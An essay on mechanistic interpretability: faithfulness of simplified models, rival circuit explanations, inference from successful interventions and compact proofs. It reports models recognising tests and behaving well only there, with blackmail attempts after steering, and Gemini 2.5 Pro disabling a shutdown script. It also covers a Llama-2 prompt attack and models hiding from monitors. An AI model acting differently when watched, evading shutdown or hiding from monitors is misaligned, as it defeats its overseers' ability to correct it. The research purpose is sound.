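Researchers often simplify a model's internal state before studying it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* showed in 2023 that the simplified version can match the original model on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones. The experiments used transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion, and simplified their internal vectors by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors.

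The simplified versions were less faithful on inputs designed to test generalisation. In some cases, they failed where the original model generalised. In others, they generalised better than the original model, so anyone using them to predict failures would have missed some of the model's errors.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small experiment on a network that had learned to compute both an easy feature and a hard one. The experiment simplified the network's internal vectors by keeping only their top principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly with two components, but it performed at chance on the hard one with fewer than four. Tests that depended only on the easy feature would have found no difference between the two-component network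 and the original.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also stand-ins, and they can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features in five language models before and after paraphrasing a sentence. The average overlap across layers corresponds to roughly 11 to 18 shared features after replacing one word with a synonym, and roughly 5 to 14 after rephrasing the whole sentence.

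A change in features does not necessarily mean that the stand-in is wrong, since the model may process the new sentence differently. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the stand-in and the layer it represents. For a transcoder, they look for a bound δ such that:

largest difference in any coordinate between MLP(h) and transcoder(h) ≤ δ, for every vector h in a region

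The region surrounds the internal vectors produced by a sentence and its paraphrases. Testing individual vectors can reveal a large gap, but it cannot rule out a larger one elsewhere. Formal verification calculates an upper bound on the gap that holds throughout the region, including at untested vectors.

The certified gap for GPT-2's layer 1 autoencoder was below 1, about as large as some of the changes that paraphrasing caused in the model itself. The gap grew in later layers. Retraining one layer 6 autoencoder to reduce its worst-case error lowered the certified bound by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

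The guarantee covers one layer at a time, because the method cannot yet follow a set of paraphrases through the whole model. A paraphrase that was not used to build the region might produce a vector outside it. Two stand-ins with different features could also both stay within the same bound, so a small gap does not show that the model uses either set of features.

### Tests that distinguish rival circuits

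More tests of the same kind can't distinguish rival explanations that predict the same result every time. In the indirect object task, for example, the rules "discard repeated names" and "prefer the name mentioned least" both give the right answer on every ordinary prompt. They differ on prompts that mention the recipient three times and the giver twice, where the first rule discards both names and the second picks the giver.

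| Explanation | Giver twice, recipient once | Giver twice, recipient three times |
|---|---|---|
| Discard repeated names | recipient | no name left |
| Prefer the name mentioned least | recipient | giver |
| What GPT-2 small favours on average | recipient | recipient, by a smaller margin |

The last row, from Nainani and colleagues' experiments, counts against the second rule as an account of the whole model, because that rule predicts the wrong name. If the three-connection circuit works by counting mentions, it should also fail on these prompts, even though it does well on ordinary ones.

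When two circuits predict the same outputs, interventions on the full model may distinguish them. If one circuit uses a connection from head X and the other uses a connection from head Y, cutting the connection from X should stop the behaviour only if the connection from Y can't also produce it. Running each circuit on its own cannot distinguish them, because both would produce the same outputs.

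Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to choose between some rival circuit explanations if the explanations work equally well for predicting and controlling the network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. Circuits that contain different connections are usually easier to tell apart, because researchers can cut those connections and see what changes.

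## What successful use shows about causes

Several circuits can explain the same behaviour, so using one successfully is not enough to show that the model works that way. The success may be evidence that it does, depending on which results the explanation ruled out. If the explanation would have fitted any result, the success is not evidence for it.

The table compares the eight cases. The third column gives an outcome that should not occur if the explanation is right, whether or not the researchers identified it beforehand. The last column gives the causal claim that the evidence best supports.

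| Case | Use | Outcome ruled out | Control | Result | Causal claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Predict failures | No extra errors when the recipient's name recurs | Repeat the giver's name | 23.4% errors, against 0.4% in the control | The heads respond to whichever names recur |
| Bracket counting | Mislead the model | Correct closing of long nested lists | None for length | Too few brackets as an internal average fell | The choice probably depends on that average |
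| Modular addition | Perturb inputs | Small successful attacks at unused frequencies | Networks with other frequencies | Attacks matched the learned frequencies and did not transfer | The network represents numbers at those frequencies |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Predict errors | Causal variable no better than other variables | Background variables | Average score of 0.78, against 0.68 | The model uses information at the chosen location |
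| Stored facts | Edit | Equal success far from the traced layer | Other layers | Nearly equal success at most layers | The edited layer can override the answer |
| Truthfulness | Steer | Equal success at random heads | Random sets of 16 heads | Often equal success with an optimised edit | Many heads can affect truthfulness |
| Gender cue | Edit | Continued reliance on gender | Random features | Gender accuracy near 50%, even after retraining | The features carried most of the usable gender information |
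| Unusual outputs | Detect | Little, since most detectors used no explicit account | Many names per character | From near-perfect to chance, depending on the task | The two kinds of output differ internally, perhaps because of the names |

The explanations for stored facts and truthfulness each ruled out an outcome that did occur. The edits still achieved their practical aim, so an intervention can succeed even when results contradict the claim about location it was based on.

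An explanation can also be correct but unnecessary for correcting a model. Deleting gendered words corrected the profession classifier about as well as removing features from its circuit did. This makes the circuit less useful, but it isn't evidence that the researchers misjudged the features.

### The argument from success

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if a circuit is causal, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. But getting the predicted effect doesn't prove that the circuit is causal, because an edit can also produce that effect by overpowering the mechanism the researcher meant to alter. The paper warns that steering may only suppress visible symptoms and leave the underlying computation unchanged.

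The argument from success to causal truth is therefore a matter of probability. It needs four premises:

1. The use achieved what the researchers intended, and not merely a good score.
2. A false explanation would probably have failed.
3. The success depended on the part of the explanation in question.
4. The model normally produces the behaviour through the mechanism that the test engaged.

If all four hold, the explanation is probably right about the causes. Each of them is open to an objection.

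### A good score for the wrong reason

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) presents this work as a good example of useful research.

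The result suggests that test awareness had been holding back misbehaviour. But a steering vector can also damage a model, which may then behave worse for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The team also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but, unlike the successful steering, did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Counting only those mentions would have made all the vectors look equally successful.

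The remedy is to use several measures that would diverge if the explanation were wrong. Here, one could count both the mentions and the misbehaviour, then repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same size. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also asks for clear criteria for success and failure, a stable causal unit and predictable effects. It finds that many current explanations do not meet these requirements, partly because the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs.

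### How far a success should move the odds

The premise that a false explanation would probably have failed does most of the work, and a standard rule of probability shows how much:

odds after success = odds before × (chance of success if true ÷ chance of success if false)

Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation is equally likely to be true or false, and a true explanation would succeed 90% of the time. If a false one would succeed 80% of the time, a success raises the odds that the explanation is true from even to only 1.125 to 1. If a false one would succeed 5% of the time, a success raises the odds to 18 to 1.

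| Chance of success if false | Probability of truth after a success | Probability of truth after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% |

Repeating an easy test makes up for this only slowly. It would take 25 independent successes on the easy test to move the odds as far as one success on the hard test. Twenty-five rewordings of one prompt are not independent, because they will tend to succeed or fail together.

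A matched control can estimate how often an edit would succeed at the wrong location. In Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment, editing one random head worked as well as editing every head in 5 of 24 cases (21%). If editing the right head would work 90% of the time, success with a single chosen head would raise the probability that it is the right one from 50% to 81%. The sample was small, so the 81% could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. For factual edits in GPT-J, the average score was 99% at the usual layer and above 96% at almost every other layer. If we treat those scores loosely as chances of success, a successful edit raises the probability that the usual layer is special from 50% to 51%.

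The timing of the prediction matters for the same reason. If researchers adjust an explanation until it fits a failure they have already seen, a false explanation will fit about as well as a true one, and the ratio falls towards 1. Quirke and Barez's prediction that their model would have trouble with long carries is therefore stronger evidence for their explanation if they made it before they saw the trouble.

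Random controls cover only one way of being wrong. Suppose the explanation has a probability of 50%. A close rival, such as a circuit that sends the same signal by another route, has 25% and would succeed 80% of the time. The remaining 25% belongs to explanations no better than a random choice, which would succeed 5% of the time. After a success, the probabilities are:

- the explanation: 68%
- the close rival: 30%
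- the random explanations: 2%

The success has nearly ruled out the random explanations, but it has also made the close rival more probable than before. A second test on which the rival would succeed only 5% of the time would be far more useful. Success on that test would raise the explanation's probability to 97%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm for researchers to discover. A realist needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Simplicity can help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well, but sometimes more than one remains.

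### Success from a theory that is partly false

Philosophers have argued about the same inference for science as a whole. In 1975, Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that were false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light is a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that fills all of space.

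The wave theory of light had passed a very hard test. Augustin Fresnel submitted it to a French prize competition in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Someone who believed that light consists of particles would have thought the spot very unlikely, so the result should have greatly raised the odds that the wave theory was true. But the theory also held that light waves travel through an ether, which does not exist.

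Later defenders of realism, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, reply that the ether did not produce the prediction. Poisson's calculation used the mathematics of how waves reinforce and cancel each other, which physicists still use. On this view, a theory's success supports only the parts that contributed to that success.

The same restriction applies to circuits. For example, the attacks on modular addition relied on the network's frequencies but not on how it combines the angles, so the explanation of that step could be wrong and the attacks would still work.

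Kyle Stanford objects that scientists can identify which parts of a theory were responsible for its success only in hindsight, after a better theory has shown which parts to keep. This is less of a problem for a short derivation about a network. A researcher can list the claims used to derive a prediction, remove each one in turn and check whether the prediction still follows. If it does, the prediction's success doesn't support the removed claim.

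### An attack with two readings

A study of Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of chat models, led to a dispute about what a successful attack shows. The researchers told the model to answer truthfully in a single word but never to say a particular word, then asked it to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The two instructions conflicted when the forbidden word was the correct answer, "California". Across many such facts, forbidding the correct answer cut the odds that the model would give it more than a thousandfold, compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

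In the version with 7 billion parameters, the researchers found that 35 of the 1,057 components that add to the residual stream at the last position (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) accounted for the suppression. They examined only the heads. Even the most important ones followed an unreliable rule. Some lowered the score of any word they attended to, and they could attend to words other than the forbidden one.

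This suggested an attack. The researchers forbade the word "floor", which has nothing to do with the bridge, and the model correctly answered "California". When they changed "an obedient assistant" in the instructions to "an obedient assistant from California", it answered "Bay".

They saw the attack as a sign that the behaviour might have no simple explanation. A faithful account would have to include every such quirk, and they suspected that the only way to predict the model's answers was to run it. A commenter thought the attack looked like a success for the explanation, because it came from studying the heads and its result was what their behaviour implied.

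The researchers replied that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. They agreed that they understood the behaviour in the sense that they could predict some interesting aspects of it. But they thought the attack was evidence that nobody could write a description that fits into a hundred pages and always predicts the most likely next word. The attack worked only some of the time, and they knew of no short rule for telling when. They also corrected their account of how they had found the attack, saying that they had searched exhaustively for the word vectors that the heads attended to most.

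Both readings are compatible with the odds calculation because they concern different claims. If the heads responded only to the forbidden word, mentioning California elsewhere should have made no difference. The result therefore favours the claim that the heads also suppress other words they attend to. The evidence for this would be stronger if "from Texas" had no such effect.

But this claim covers only some of the 35 components, and it does not imply the answer "Bay". The researchers' best guess was that "Bay" was the model's second choice. On their own copy of the model, the attack produced "San Francisco" instead. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version, but they could not find a similar one for the 70-billion-parameter version.

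### What a mechanism can do and what it does

Even a hard test of the right claim can activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. James Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, helps explain why. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* summarises it as understanding causes by what would change if someone manipulated parts of a system. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning its needle back does not prevent one, so the barometer does not cause the storm.

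This gives editing an advantage over prediction and detection. A probe that predicts a model's errors may be reading something that correlates with them without causing them, while an edit that changes the answer has changed something that affects it. Woodward adds that a proper intervention on a variable must affect the outcome only through that variable. Otherwise, the researcher may attribute the effect to the wrong variable.

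His standard for being a cause is easy to meet, however. The layer at which someone edits a fact meets it, since changing that layer's output changes the answer. A circuit explanation is usually meant to show more. Turning on a sprinkler would make the lawn wet, but that does not mean the sprinkler made it wet this morning. Similarly, to explain the model's ordinary behaviour, researchers have to show that the proposed mechanism is the one at work in ordinary runs.

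Carl Craver distinguishes how a mechanism could produce a phenomenon from how it actually does. One of his examples is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 published equations that describe the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre very accurately. They had pictured particles moving within the membrane to let ions through, but cautioned that the equations' success was no evidence for this picture. The actual mechanism became clear only when later researchers studied the channels in the membrane.

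*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies Craver's warnings to neural networks. It criticises a tendency to treat finding the components that affect a behaviour as a full explanation. A mechanism also includes what the components do and how they are organised, and an account that omits these can give a false sense of understanding.

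*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a patch may change the output through a dormant parallel pathway rather than the subspace thought to be responsible, as Makelov and colleagues had argued for edited facts. The paper's own test is whether a patch's effect depends on which variable is carried by the donor run, the run that supplies the copied value. Suppose a researcher believes that a subspace carries the name of a city. Patching from a prompt about Rome should move the answer towards Rome, while patching from a prompt that differs from the original only in punctuation should not. If both patches have the same effect, the researcher has misidentified what the subspace carries. A patch could pass this test and still work through a dormant pathway, because the test checks for a different fault.

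A defender of the argument from success can reply that researchers can study the intact model too, by checking whether the proposed variable takes the predicted values in ordinary runs. They can also remove the proposed route and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, and equally large changes elsewhere don't affect the behaviour, a dormant pathway becomes a much less plausible explanation.

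When a component is removed, other components may take over its role, as the Backup Name Movers did in GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind lists this kind of self-repair among the reasons full reverse-engineering still seems far off.

### When an omission is justified

Every circuit explanation leaves something out, so getting the causes right cannot require completeness. *Mechanistic?* (2024) argues that an explanation must be distilled before a person can use it, and causal abstraction offers a formal standard for distilling it faithfully. The remaining question is which details a researcher may leave out.

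Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should contain only what makes a difference to the thing explained. One starts with a detailed causal model and removes details, or makes them less specific, as long as the model still implies the outcome. To explain why a gas's pressure rises when its volume shrinks, textbooks assume that its molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but the false assumption shows readers that collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume.

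By this standard, whether an explanation can leave out a detail depends on the question. The three-step algorithm for indirect objects ignores the object in the sentence. This omission is harmless when explaining why GPT-2 small usually names the recipient, but it is a serious gap when explaining why the model names the giver in a sentence about a bone.

Angela Potochnik takes a more permissive view, in which scientists look for causal patterns that serve their purposes and may misdescribe even a factor that matters, as long as it lies outside the pattern they care about. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) discusses an example of this kind, economists' assumption that people are perfectly rational. It distinguishes abstraction, which leaves the inner workings of something unspecified, from idealization, which describes it in a fictional way.

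Circuit research uses both abstraction and idealization. Leaving the MLP layers in place without explaining them is an abstraction. Replacing everything outside the circuit with an average is closer to an idealization, because the intact model does not run with those values. An idealization can create the mechanism that the researcher then reports, as may have happened with the three-connection circuit for indirect objects.

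Strevens and Potochnik both hold that what an explanation may omit depends on its purpose. They do not say how a researcher can discover that an omitted part mattered. Average scores are a poor way to find out, because averaging hides effects that are rare or cancel each other out.

### Proofs that penalise omissions

When an explanation is used to prove something about a model's performance, every omission weakens the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

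The models share a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. With the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 receives about 53% of the attention and the three 9s share the rest, so the models still output 10.

The simplest proof doesn't use the mechanism and runs the model on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. It has to set everything the explanation does not account for to the values that would harm the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

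An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary ablation. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer ahead by 1.5 logits, and an unexplained part changes that lead by anything from −2 to +2, with an average of 0. Mean ablation leaves the lead at 1.5, so the explanation looks complete. In the worst case, the right answer falls behind by 0.5, so the proof cannot count it as correct.

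The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies. Cost is the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | What it uses | Accuracy guaranteed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths and its indifference to word order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The fuller account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

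The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if these models are right on those inputs, they must be right on the others. The sub-cubic proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for each group. Its guarantee of 70.2% accuracy does not mean that the model fails on the other 30% of inputs. The guarantee is lower than the model's actual accuracy because using the explanation to rule out some possibilities would take more computation.

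When Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero, accuracy did not fall. By the usual ablation tests, an explanation can leave that part out, but a proof still has to bound how much that part could lower accuracy.

The guarantee also reflects how well the explanation fits each model. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number. Guarantees were tighter for models where this was closer to the truth, even among proofs of the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation.

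A loose guarantee is harder to interpret. When the researchers separately simplified the token embedding matrix and the attention head's query and key matrices, each simplification introduced only a small error. But they could not explain why the errors did not build up, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. A true explanation can therefore fail this test, so success is much more informative than failure.

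A guarantee about a model's behavior supports an explanation when it is tight and takes little compute to prove. Validity and tightness alone are not enough, because a proof is valid whatever anyone believes about the mechanism, and brute force gives the tightest guarantee without any explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. So far the evidence comes from a toy task. Gross and colleagues suggest considering the typical case instead of the worst case, using heuristic arguments of the kind that ARC hopes to use to detect anomalies.

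### Usefulness as the standard

Some researchers do not think interpretability needs to identify the true mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) is openly instrumentalist. It treats hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network, and considers the model good enough if it helps predict responses to new inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) relates such views to the pragmatism of William James and John Dewey, for whom two theories that support the same predictions and interventions are equivalent in practice. It accepts that a circuit that allows reliable intervention is valuable, but warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on easy measures.

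Google DeepMind recommends judging research by its results on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a problem that matters for the safety of future AI. The team had come to doubt that complete reverse-engineering was achievable, and noted that partial understanding had been enough for the useful results so far. It also recommends trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this causal claim without looking inside the model, by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied.

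This position still leaves room for explanation. The essay counts handmade adversarial examples and predictions about interventions as proxy tasks, so the repeated names and the distractor brackets would both be the right type of task. But it doesn't consider GPT-2 small or toy models good places to start, because their quirks may not carry over to current systems. The essay also accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a detector that recognises lies only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

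Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse transformer study, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural testing to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and exposes wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. He also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works. This matters for the argument from success because, when an edit works for an unknown reason, researchers can't tell from its success where it will stop working.

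Gao concedes that full understanding has no exact definition, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker measures and tighten them over time.

One commenter on the essay calls the goal unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, and nobody can hold all of it in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The same requirement made the compact proofs so hard to tighten. The commenter once hoped that good heuristic arguments would avoid it, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make this hard in practice. Another commenter defends the ambitious goal, arguing that simpler monitoring encourages models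 to hide what the monitor looks for and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

Other critics reject the aim more broadly. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks says he has been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and that its disappointments were foreseeable. He and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that a very large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the critic argues that auditing a model for deception is out of reach because nobody has properly specified how to list all its features.

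These objections matter most for uses that require a complete explanation of the model. An audit for deception has to show that deception is absent, and any part of the model that the auditor cannot explain might contain it. Predicting that a repeated name will cause errors requires only one correct claim about a few attention heads. A critic can accept that claim and still doubt that many more like it would be enough for an audit.
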